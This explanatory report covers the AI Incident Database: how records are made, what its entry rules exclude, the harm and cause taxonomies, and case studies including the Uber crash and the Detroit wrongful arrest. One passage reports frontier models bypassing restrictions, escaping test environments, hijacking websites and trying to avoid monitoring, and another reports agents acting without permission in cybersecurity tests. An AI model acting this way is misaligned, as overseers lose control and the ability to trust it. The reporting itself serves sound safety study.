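# What the AI Incident Database shows about unreliable AI systems

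## What the AI Incident Database records and what it leaves out

The AI Incident Database is a public online archive of events in which, according to published sources, an AI system harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Each event has one numbered record, to which editors attach news articles, court filings and other documents about it. In many of these events, a person misused a working tool, for instance by cloning someone's voice for a scam. In others, the system was unreliable, meaning that it made mistakes or broke down while doing the task people had given it. Record 1695, for example, concerns note-taking software that reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical file.

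Most AI failures do not get into the AI Incident Database, partly because the editors' rules exclude them and partly because nobody outside the organisation concerned hears of them. Anyone using the database to learn how AI systems fail at their work therefore needs to know first how a failure gets in.

### Origins and size

McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes with AI because the field had no shared record of them. One of his models was aviation, which keeps databases of past accidents and near-accidents. He partly credited the industry's study of its own failures for the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. His other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public list that assigns a number to each known software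 security flaw and held 141,076 entries at the time. Other people can use a flaw's number to cite it, rate its severity and build tools around it, so the list's maintainers don't have to.

McGregor borrowed only partly from aviation. Aviation records contain flight data and the findings of expert investigators, whereas he filled his archive with articles from the popular, trade and academic press.

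McGregor built the database at the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and which has both companies and non-profit groups on its board. That mixed membership is why the database contains no verdicts on the incidents. McGregor described a disagreement from 2018, when Google released a dataset meant to reduce bias in image recognition and a working group at the Partnership discussed endorsing it. The members could not agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all, and the Partnership did not endorse the dataset. McGregor therefore designed the database to hold the sources side by side and left outside groups to add their own classifications. At first the incidents had no titles, because he expected companies and campaigners to struggle to agree on the wording.

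The AI Incident Database launched publicly in November 2020, according to its blog. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which began recruiting its founding staff in March 2022, now stewards the project, according to the database's contact page.

In 2020 the archive held just over 1,000 reports, a count of documents rather than events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), by the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, lists 101 new incidents for the three months to the end of October 2025, numbered 1153 through 1253. Later roundups list 108 for the following three months (Atherton, 2026), 109 in the May 2026 edition and 148 in the August 2026 edition, which brought the series to number 1618 at the end of July. In September 2026 the newest record on the home page was incident 1697, and its source document was report 7977.

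The database's record numbers run a little ahead of the true count because, when editors discover that two records describe one event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) found 1,597 records in a complete copy of the database dated 27 July 2026, when the numbering was at or near 1618.

### From report to record

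In a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing legal errors that an AI tool had generated. The database lists the filing as incident 1558. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses it several times as a worked example. The guide, now in a second version dated 1 October 2026, explains how editors should treat each submission.

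Someone first submits a document, which the database calls a *report*, with its web address, title, author, dates and full text. The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new report to it, because a second newspaper article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's notice is more evidence about the same event. Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, already had 18 reports in 2020.

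If no record exists, the editor works through five questions before creating an *incident*. Applied to the bankruptcy motion, they run roughly like this:

1. Is there a specific event? Yes: one firm filed one motion, on a known date.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact product may remain unknown, so long as the source establishes that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm? The errors came out of the tool and went into the motion.
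4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss? The court and the parties had to deal with a defective filing.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essentials.

The third question requires the most judgement, and Atherton and McGregor give editors a but-for test to answer it. The editor considers whether much the same harm would probably have come about in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. If so, the editor excludes the event. A leak of employee data from a company's AI training programme fails the test if the cause was ordinary bad access controls, since the AI was only the reason for collecting the data. The system does not have to be the sole or main cause, and an event can pass the test whether the tool malfunctioned or did exactly what a criminal wanted.

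An event counts as *near harm* only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because the safeguard was built in. The archive therefore leaves out malfunctions that a system's own safeguards contained, even though those malfunctions would interest an engineer studying reliability.

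The database classifies material that describes a danger without a qualifying event as an *issue*. Examples include a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack, and a statistical study that reports a pattern of errors without identifying individual cases. A newspaper story about a single error may therefore count as an incident, even though a careful measurement of how often the system makes such errors does not.

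Editors normally classify a separate event as a *variant* of a known incident only if it involves the same system and has substantially similar causes and harms. If the system is unknown in either case, they usually just link the two records as related. They may also create a full new incident if combining the events would hide different actors, places or official responses.

Incidents in the database vary widely in size. Among the records in Atherton's August roundup, two delivery robots from different companies reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart in March 2026, and each crash has its own incident number. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and those bans share one number. Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023, which is also recorded as one incident.

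For each new record, an editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, then tags the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. Editors collect public claims without determining whether each one is true, so a record is not a finding of fault. Under the guide, editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a pending lawsuit and are just as cautious about a settlement without an admission. They may state the event outright in the title only if a court or regulator has formally found a violation or a company has admitted the event. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the record or remove it.

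Even a well-supported record does not establish a technical defect. The August batch includes a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke, and motions by several lawyers whom courts sanctioned over citations that AI had invented. A simple count weights these incidents equally, though the evidence that a system failed is much stronger for the motions.

### What the entry rules remove

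Atherton and McGregor write that an invented citation becomes an incident when it enters a consequential legal process, while one that someone corrects in a private draft is normally a product error. Incident 1558 would not be in the database if a colleague at Sullivan & Cromwell had spotted the errors while the motion was still a draft, even though the tool would have failed in the same way.

The same principle excludes many other kinds of unreliability. Failures on benchmarks (the standard tests that developers run on models) are not incidents, and neither are false chatbot statements that nobody relied on. Routine downtime is also excluded. Under the guide, thousands of users reporting that a service is offline does not amount to harm, although an outage that interrupted emergency care would qualify. These exclusions are presumptions, and a documented consequence can override any of them.

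The rule makes sense because an archive that admitted every software defect would be useless to the product managers and engineers for whom McGregor designed it. But it also means that whether a failure appears depends on both the system making an error and everyone around it failing to catch that error. A hospital with inaccurate note-taking software could be absent from the archive because its doctors are vigilant, just as a hospital with excellent software could be.

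A news report in September 2026 made it a little clearer how much lies below the threshold. In *Scoop*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which the companies' most advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to unnamed sources, models had bypassed restrictions, escaped from closed test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring, some in testing and some in the real world. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm, and Mills gave no number for those that had.

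The gap between the tens of thousands of episodes and the database's 1,697 incident numbers is mostly not an undercount, because the guide would exclude an episode without harm or near harm. Some of the testing consisted of deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, and the total includes attempts that failed. Companies also run so many tests that a small rate yields a large number. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial experiment, and Mills's sources put the companies' test runs in the hundreds of thousands or more. Some of the episodes also don't show unreliability in the ordinary sense, since an agent that breaks out of its test environment to finish a job has not necessarily failed at the job. The report is better evidence that the companies hold most of the information about such episodes, and that many of the episodes had yet to become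 public.

The AI Incident Database can include events that happened during tests once someone publishes an account of their consequences. Incident 1633, dated 26 July 2026, groups four reports about AI agents that acted without permission during cybersecurity tests. One is the UK AI Security Institute's own account, and another is a Reuters article that linked agents to new security breaches.

### Qualifying events that never arrive

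Other failures would pass all five questions but may never reach an editor. Whether they do depends on whether a journalist, court or official has published something about them, the language of the publication, press freedom and legal access in the country, and whether the editors have time to look. Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to underrepresent harm to marginalised groups and harm that occurs inside private organisations or through routine administration. Much unreliable performance occurs in routine administration.

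The database's counts can depend heavily on where its editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the August 2026 batch concern Kosovo, a small country. Atherton explained that reports of manipulated election videos had prompted him to read the local press and then go back through older coverage that foreign media had ignored. He warned readers not to take the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs there. It may also suggest that a similar search in almost any other country would find a similar number of incidents.

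Some incidents are also added to the database years after they happen. A wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead, did not receive an incident number until mid-2026. A chart of incidents by year will therefore undercount the most recent years until editors add the missing incidents.

Comparison with other collections suggests that the AI Incident Database is incomplete even for events that reached the news. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged it with the AIAAIC repository and a monitor that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs by grouping news reports. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016. The database and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. Those 6,129 should not all be counted as omissions,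 because the three collections use different definitions and the researchers relied on a language model to screen and code the entries.

Companies rarely report AI failures in their filings to the US securities regulator, the SEC. Chincholikar and Chawla took the 1,389 incidents from 2019 onwards in their copy of the AI Incident Database and linked 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months. Four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in those reports, and three more appeared only as a lawsuit or regulatory matter. Two of the four cost the companies hundreds of millions of dollars: about $304 million at Zillow, which shut down its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and $478 million at General Motors over its driverless-car unit, Cruise. The companies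 disclosed none of the 57 errors in the sample that were made by generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

According to the study, this does not show that companies broke disclosure rules. Securities filings exist to tell investors what could matter to them, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents. The study offers only indirect evidence about missing records because it started from events that were already in the archive. An editor who relied on these filings would learn of almost no incidents, so the archive has to depend on outsiders noticing them.

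Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar figure in their larger collection. Companies had themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to filings, or 1.7%. Their data include the AI Incident Database, so the two figures are not fully independent. They add that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. A legal duty to report may therefore add no incidents to the public archive.

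These figures cannot be used to estimate how many qualifying events are missing, and the editors do not offer an estimate. Atherton and McGregor answer the criticism by calling the archive strongest as "a map of documented events" and of the public claims and institutional responses around them, and weakest when researchers treat it as a complete census. The defence is fair, because McGregor's original aim was to let people find out what can go wrong when someone deploys a system, and a single well-documented case can do that. The guide also cautions that a sector or country with no records may still have had incidents, and that counts cannot be used to rank the safety of systems without a measure of how much people use each one. Researchers who count incidents by company should also note the date of their copy, because a company's total can change when editors merge two entries for it, even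 without a new incident.

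## How incidents are classified by harm and by technical cause

Outside groups classify incidents by harm or by cause using sets of labels called *taxonomies*, which they attach to the records. Anyone who wants to count unreliable systems separately from voice-cloning scams has to use these labels or read every record.

Four taxonomies have each covered a hundred or more incidents since 2021. Two include the technical cause of a failure, one deals only with harm, and one sorts incidents into broad types of risk. An incident can therefore count as a system failure under one taxonomy but not as an AI harm under another.

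### Robustness, specification and assurance

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, contributed the first taxonomy. According to *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), a changing group of Georgetown students used it to classify every incident then in the database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) reports 100 annotations.

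Most of the fields described the circumstances, such as how severe the harm was, which sector it happened in and how independently the system operated. For the one field on technical causes, annotators chose from robustness, specification and assurance, or marked the cause as unknown.

A *robustness* failure meant that the system operated unsafely because of features of its environment, changes in it, or the inputs the system received. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET paper organized around the same three categories, describes imaginary driverless taxis that brake whenever they detect a human face near the windscreen. The taxis do well on the test range, but when a concert tour puts Bruce Springsteen's face on city buses, taxis across the country start stopping short in traffic.

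A *specification* failure meant that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended. Arnold and Toner, for example, imagine software that runs a utility's power plants for profit. During a long heatwave it drives the turbines until dozens of them fail, because its algorithm doesn't account for wear and tear. An *assurance* failure meant that people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it ran. The totals on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page add up to 118 for 100 incidents, so annotators must sometimes have chosen more than one option.

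Robustness comes closest to unreliable performance, but the boundary is unclear. Read literally, the definition of specification covers nearly any malfunction, because no designer intends a translation tool to mistranslate. Arnold and Toner describe it more narrowly, as a system pursuing something subtly different from what people wanted. On that reading, a system that pursues the right goal but performs badly on ordinary inputs doesn't fit any category well.

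### The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy

CSET's second taxonomy classifies incidents by harm. Its annotators applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, according to CSET's documentation. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted 214 incidents with these labels in the database.

Hoffmann and Frase require four elements for an AI harm: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. A harm *event* is one where harm definitely occurred, while a harm *issue* is one where it did not but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. CSET treats near misses as a kind of issue, whereas the database's editors accept them as incidents.

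The requirement of a direct link excludes some events that look like AI accidents. In 2017 a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, but staff had failed to engage its brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

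Annotators also separated tangible from intangible harm. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly. CSET tracked three kinds: detrimental content such as misinformation, different treatment of people because of a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

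Annotators also recorded whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred, or was only possible. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate these levels with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. The same technical failure is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty.

The taxonomy has no field for technical cause. The closest fields listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page are a yes, no or maybe answer on whether the technology is linked to the harm, and a free-text description of the "AI tools and methods". According to the instructions for the second field, annotators will probably lack the information to complete it. A "yes" on the link does not establish that the system malfunctioned, because Hoffmann and Frase also accept deliberate misuse and systems that work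 as intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) later sorted incidents by how the harm came about, with failures of the AI as one of six mechanisms.

This makes the taxonomy a poor tool for finding unreliable systems, as one of Hoffmann and Frase's own examples shows. A Scottish football club installed an AI camera to follow the ball during broadcasts. In a match in October 2020, it kept following a referee's bald head instead. The camera clearly failed at its task, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the fans or the referee were harmed.

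### Goals, methods and failures

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor set out to label technical causes in more detail. Their Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy has three linked parts: what the system was for, how its developers built it, and what went wrong technically. Annotators can add a label when no existing one fits.

Incident 72 illustrates the procedure. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. According to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and the bulldozer especially worried the police because attackers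 had used such vehicles before.

The annotator begins with the goal, which is nearly always clear even from a short news article and in this case is "Translation". The annotator then retrieves past incidents with the same goal. Pittaras and McGregor use two, one about gender bias in Google Translate and one about a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

Next the annotator works out the likely method from the articles, the methods recorded for the similar incidents, and knowledge of how engineers build translation systems. One article said that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, which directly supports the label "Neural Network". The example also includes "Distributional Learning", which roughly means learning what words mean from the words that tend to appear near them.

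After choosing a method, the annotator searches past incidents again, this time for systems built the same way, and infers the likely causes of failure. For incident 72, these are "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias", which means that some kinds of example are over- or under-represented in the training data. As support, the annotator cites a passage that describes Arabic as particularly hard for translation software because of its many dialects.

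Annotators mark each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They also attach the passages that support the label and can add comments explaining their reasoning, so that later readers can check the inference and upgrade or downgrade the label.

The causes given for incident 72 are informed guesses, because none of the passages in the example describes Facebook's training data. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* reports, citing the newspaper Haaretz, that Arabic speakers said the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". This is consistent with either too few training examples of the man's dialect or a fault in how the software processed the text before translating it, and engineers would have to fix the two differently. Neither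 label covers the officers' decision to arrest a man because of an automatic translation, since the taxonomy includes only technical causes.

Relying on past incidents can also spread mistakes. If early annotators wrongly attribute translation errors to biased data, later annotators will see that label on similar incidents and be more likely to choose it. Fifty records that list the same cause are therefore weaker evidence for it than fifty independent diagnoses would be.

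In 2023, Pittaras and McGregor reported a pilot covering 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The annotators, who were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise in machine learning or AI safety, assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes to each incident. They marked 51% of all their labels as only "potential". That percentage includes labels for goals, which are nearly always known, so it was probably higher for causes alone.

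Annotators took 20 to 30 minutes to classify an incident when they also had to devise new labels, and about three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. By 2024 the taxonomy covered 188 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. The most frequent "known" cause on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "Generalization Failure", meaning that a system failed to apply what it had learned to new cases. "Known" means that an annotator was nearly certain of the cause, which is weaker than confirmation by an investigator.

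Paeth and colleagues point out that the database contains many incidents in which nothing technical failed, such as deepfakes that came out as their makers wanted. They suggest that annotators need not apply a taxonomy of failures to these incidents. Some of the labels are also ambiguous. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" is among the most common known failures, but it could describe a text generator that makes mistakes or one that writes propaganda as instructed. An incident with a technical-failure label is therefore not necessarily a case of unreliable performance.

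### The MIT risk taxonomy

Human annotators have labelled at most a few hundred incidents under any of these taxonomies. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) instead used a large language model to classify incidents across the whole database from their reports, and describes the work as a proof of concept. The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks taken from other publications. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives results for 988 incidents, and the *How is AI harming us?* page on the project's own website, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, covers 1,600.

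For each incident, the model records whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. It also assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains and a narrower subdomain. Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", with potentially significant consequences.

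The model must assign each incident to a single subdomain, even when several fit. If a lawyer files a motion containing citations that a chatbot invented, the chatbot has performed unreliably (7.3) and produced false information (3.1), and the lawyer has trusted it too much (5.1). Arnold and Toner imagine a skin-cancer app that was trained mainly on northern Europeans and misses cancers on darker skin. They call this a robustness failure, but it would fit equally well in the MIT taxonomy's subdomain 1.3, unequal performance across groups. Subdomain 7.3 will therefore miss some incidents in which a system performed its task badly.

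It also gives little detail about technical causes. A system that was never good enough for its job and one that worked until conditions changed would both belong in 7.3, although an engineer would want to treat them differently.

### Conflicting labels on incident 30

In early 2018 Tesla missed its target of making 2,500 Model 3 cars a week and borrowed workers from Panasonic to help assemble batteries by hand. The database lists this as incident 30, "Poor Performance of Tesla Factory Robots", with 28 reports.

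On the AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* page, the MIT labels place the event in subdomain 7.3, with an AI as the main cause and an unintentional outcome. CSET's harm annotators contradict this in a note on the same page, where they concluded that the delay and financial loss could not be linked to the robots' performance and resulted from management's misallocation of resources. Accordingly, CSET's charts show no manufacturing incidents that met its definition of AI harm, although the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists three manufacturing incidents in total.

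The news reports give some support to both classifications. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "excessive automation" had been his mistake, which sounds like a bad management decision. He also said the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts that was not working, which sounds more like a machinery failure, though not obviously an AI failure. CSET's annotators could decide that the event was not an AI harm, but the language model had to choose a category, and 7.3 may have been the closest.

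The labels also disagree on simpler matters. The main record dates the incident to October 2016, while both sets of CSET annotators dated it to 2018. A test copy of the AI Incident Database page shows that the students who applied the first taxonomy chose "harm to physical health/safety", even though their description mentions only a production shortfall. A chart of failures by year or by harm would differ depending on which fields were used.

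### How far to trust the labels

Two annotators independently assigned CSET's harm labels to each incident, their colleagues reviewed the results, and CSET made random quality checks before publication. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

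The disagreements were more frequent for intangible harm. CSET eventually stopped distinguishing intangible harm that had happened from intangible harm that might happen, because the distinction was unclear and the reports often lacked enough detail. Its labels for deaths and injuries are therefore probably more reliable than its labels for harm to rights.

*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a small test of the method behind the MIT labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, using only the reports in the database. The tracker's team measured how often the reviewers agreed, then had them settle on one answer for each incident. The team compared those answers with the classifications of eight language models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

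On subdomains, the models that scored below the human level of agreement did so by about 10 percentage points. The sample had only 10 incidents, so that gap is a single incident, and the team did not consider it meaningful. The sample is also too small to show that the models are as good as the experts. For example, if a model matched the agreed answer on 8 of the 10 incidents, its long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

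These scores can shift easily. In the pilot, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was slightly below the human level on subdomains at first, but reached or passed it after the team clarified the instructions for a different taxonomy, the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The new instructions might have influenced the model's subdomain answers, but a chance change on one incident would have had the same effect.

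The comparison also somewhat favored the models, because the team compared the two humans with each other but compared the models with the answer the humans had agreed on after discussion. If two reviewers were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on only 64% of incidents. They would agree slightly more often than that because they would occasionally make the same mistake. If their agreed answer were always correct, a model that was also right 80% of the time would match it on 80% of incidents, and so would appear to beat the humans while being no more accurate than either of them.

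The pilot provides almost no evidence about unreliable systems in particular. The team chose one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten came from the domain that contains subdomain 7.3. Ten incidents also cannot cover even half of the 24 subdomains counted in the tracker's report. The team plans a larger study. It also intends to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which could change the number of incidents in 7.3 even though the incidents themselves would be the same.

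### Why outsiders seldom know the cause

Experts and models could agree perfectly on an incident's technical cause and still be wrong, because both rely on the same news reports. Those reports usually lack technical detail because, as Hoffmann and Frase note, developers rarely publish how they built their systems. Paeth and colleagues give the example of two car crashes, one in which the car brakes suddenly on a motorway for no reason and another in which it misreads a stop sign. Published accounts often lack the information an editor would need to tell such failures apart.

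Some of the missing information may not exist anywhere. Customers can modify a system or connect it to other software, so its developer may not know exactly what was running. Logs may be incomplete or destroyed. An incident that lasts for years is even harder to document, because the company may have replaced the model several times. For these reasons, Paeth and colleagues expect that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps.

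To establish a cause, an investigator also has to work out what would have happened if the system had behaved differently, which nobody can observe directly. Engineers with access to the system can at least rerun it with one thing changed. For incident 72, they would need the exact text that Facebook's software received, the version of the model that translated it, and its results on similar phrases from the same dialect. A journalist writing about the arrest had access to none of these.

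## Five recorded failures and what investigators found

Some investigators get the access that journalists lack. A federal agency obtained the data from a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona, and lawsuits revealed the details of a wrongful arrest in Detroit and a faulty home-care algorithm in Arkansas. There is less evidence about why a law firm filed a defective court motion and why a coding agent deleted a company's database.

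### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with software meant to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, got the car's data from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.

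To predict an object's path, the software combined the usual goal of that type of object with the positions where it had already tracked it. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It also treated anything it had classified as "other" as stationary. The car's data show what followed:

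| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
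| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown her moving across the road, but the software kept discarding them. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk anyway. The software might have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

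The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the car's maximum on a good surface. At 43 mph, a car braking that hard needs about 27 metres to stop, and this one had about 22 metres left. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, in case the alarm was false, and the operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. It would not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

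The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. Research cited by the NTSB has consistently found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and notice fewer when the system seldom fails, so a lone operator was a weak safeguard even without a phone.

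Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's standard braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

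The NTSB's findings also contradicted some of the press articles attached to *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database. An early Quartz article placed Herzberg at a crosswalk, but the nearest one was 380 feet away. A later Guardian article called the road poorly lit, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night found enough light to see someone crossing. Other articles blamed a software bug, which was closer to the truth, but the one-second delay and the loss of tracking history were both part of Uber's design.

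The database's MIT labels place the crash in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, with an AI as the main cause. The NTSB instead named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the NTSB expected software under development to make errors and so concentrated on why nothing else stopped the car.

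### The Detroit face match

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for the theft and held him for about 30 hours, although he had not been in the shop.

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the search. Williams's lawyers hired King, a biometrics researcher, who worked from police documents and sworn testimony. Face recognition software converts a face into a mathematical description, compares it with the descriptions of stored photographs and lists the most similar photographs. It is meant to suggest candidates and cannot establish that two photographs show the same person.

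Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's video with about 49 million images, using two algorithms that each returned 243 candidates. According to staff, a search always produced either 243 candidates or none, so a full list did not mean that any of the matches were good. A photograph from Williams's expired driving licence came ninth on one list, and the other list had none of his licence photographs. His current licence photograph was in the collection but appeared on neither list. A separate search of an FBI system returned no candidates.

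The still used for the search was low in resolution and showed the thief at an angle, wearing a baseball cap, with shadows over part of his face. The police analyst rated the image "poor" and recorded that eight features, including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline, were obstructed or not visible. The analyst still picked Williams from the list as a possible match. A supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it, and nobody in Detroit's intelligence unit made an independent comparison.

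The software had no further part in the case. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed for Williams, the state police's report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up. A sales assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective showed the line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video. The contractor reportedly knew that face recognition had already produced a match, and she compared the photographs with a still from the video.

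The contractor's choice added almost no evidence, because it only confirmed the resemblance to the figure in the video that had led the software to list Williams. The complaint alleges that the detective nonetheless told the magistrate that face recognition had come back with a "hit", and did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness.

These are one side's allegations, and a settlement ended the case in 2024, but some of them have other support. King's review of the testimony also found that the contractor had never seen the thief in person, and the complaint quotes Detroit's police chief at the time calling the detective's work "sloppy". White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay $300,000. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the settlement also sets rules for how police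 use face recognition. They must have independent and reliable evidence before arresting someone the technology has suggested, train officers, and audit cases since 2017 in which they used it to get an arrest warrant.

The AI Incident Database's labels for *Incident 74* fit this history badly. CSET's student annotators rated the system's autonomy "high", which their taxonomy defines as no human involvement in carrying out the action. But an analyst, a supervisor, a detective, a contractor and a magistrate all made decisions between the search and the arrest. The main record also dates the incident to 30 January 2020, three weeks after the police arrested Williams.

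CSET's annotators chose specification and assurance as the technical problem, but not robustness, even though the poor image is the clearest technical weakness in King's account. The MIT labels put the arrest in subdomain 1.3, unequal performance across groups, so a researcher who counts only incidents in subdomain 7.3 would miss it. Williams is Black, and the complaint cites government tests of algorithms from the company whose software produced the list containing his photograph. In those tests, the algorithms misidentified Black people far more often than white people. Race may therefore have contributed to the false match, but a single search cannot show that it did, and the poor image could have been enough to cause the error by itself.

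### The Arkansas care algorithm

Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care people with disabilities received through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The algorithm calculated the hours from answers to a health questionnaire. When the state introduced it, many people lost a large part of their care even though their health and needs had not changed since the previous year.

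Hoffmann reports that the algorithm mishandled major health problems such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, causing incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. These were ordinary inputs, since any home-care programme for disabled people will have members with cerebral palsy. Checking a few sample cases by hand might have exposed the errors before the state relied on the results.

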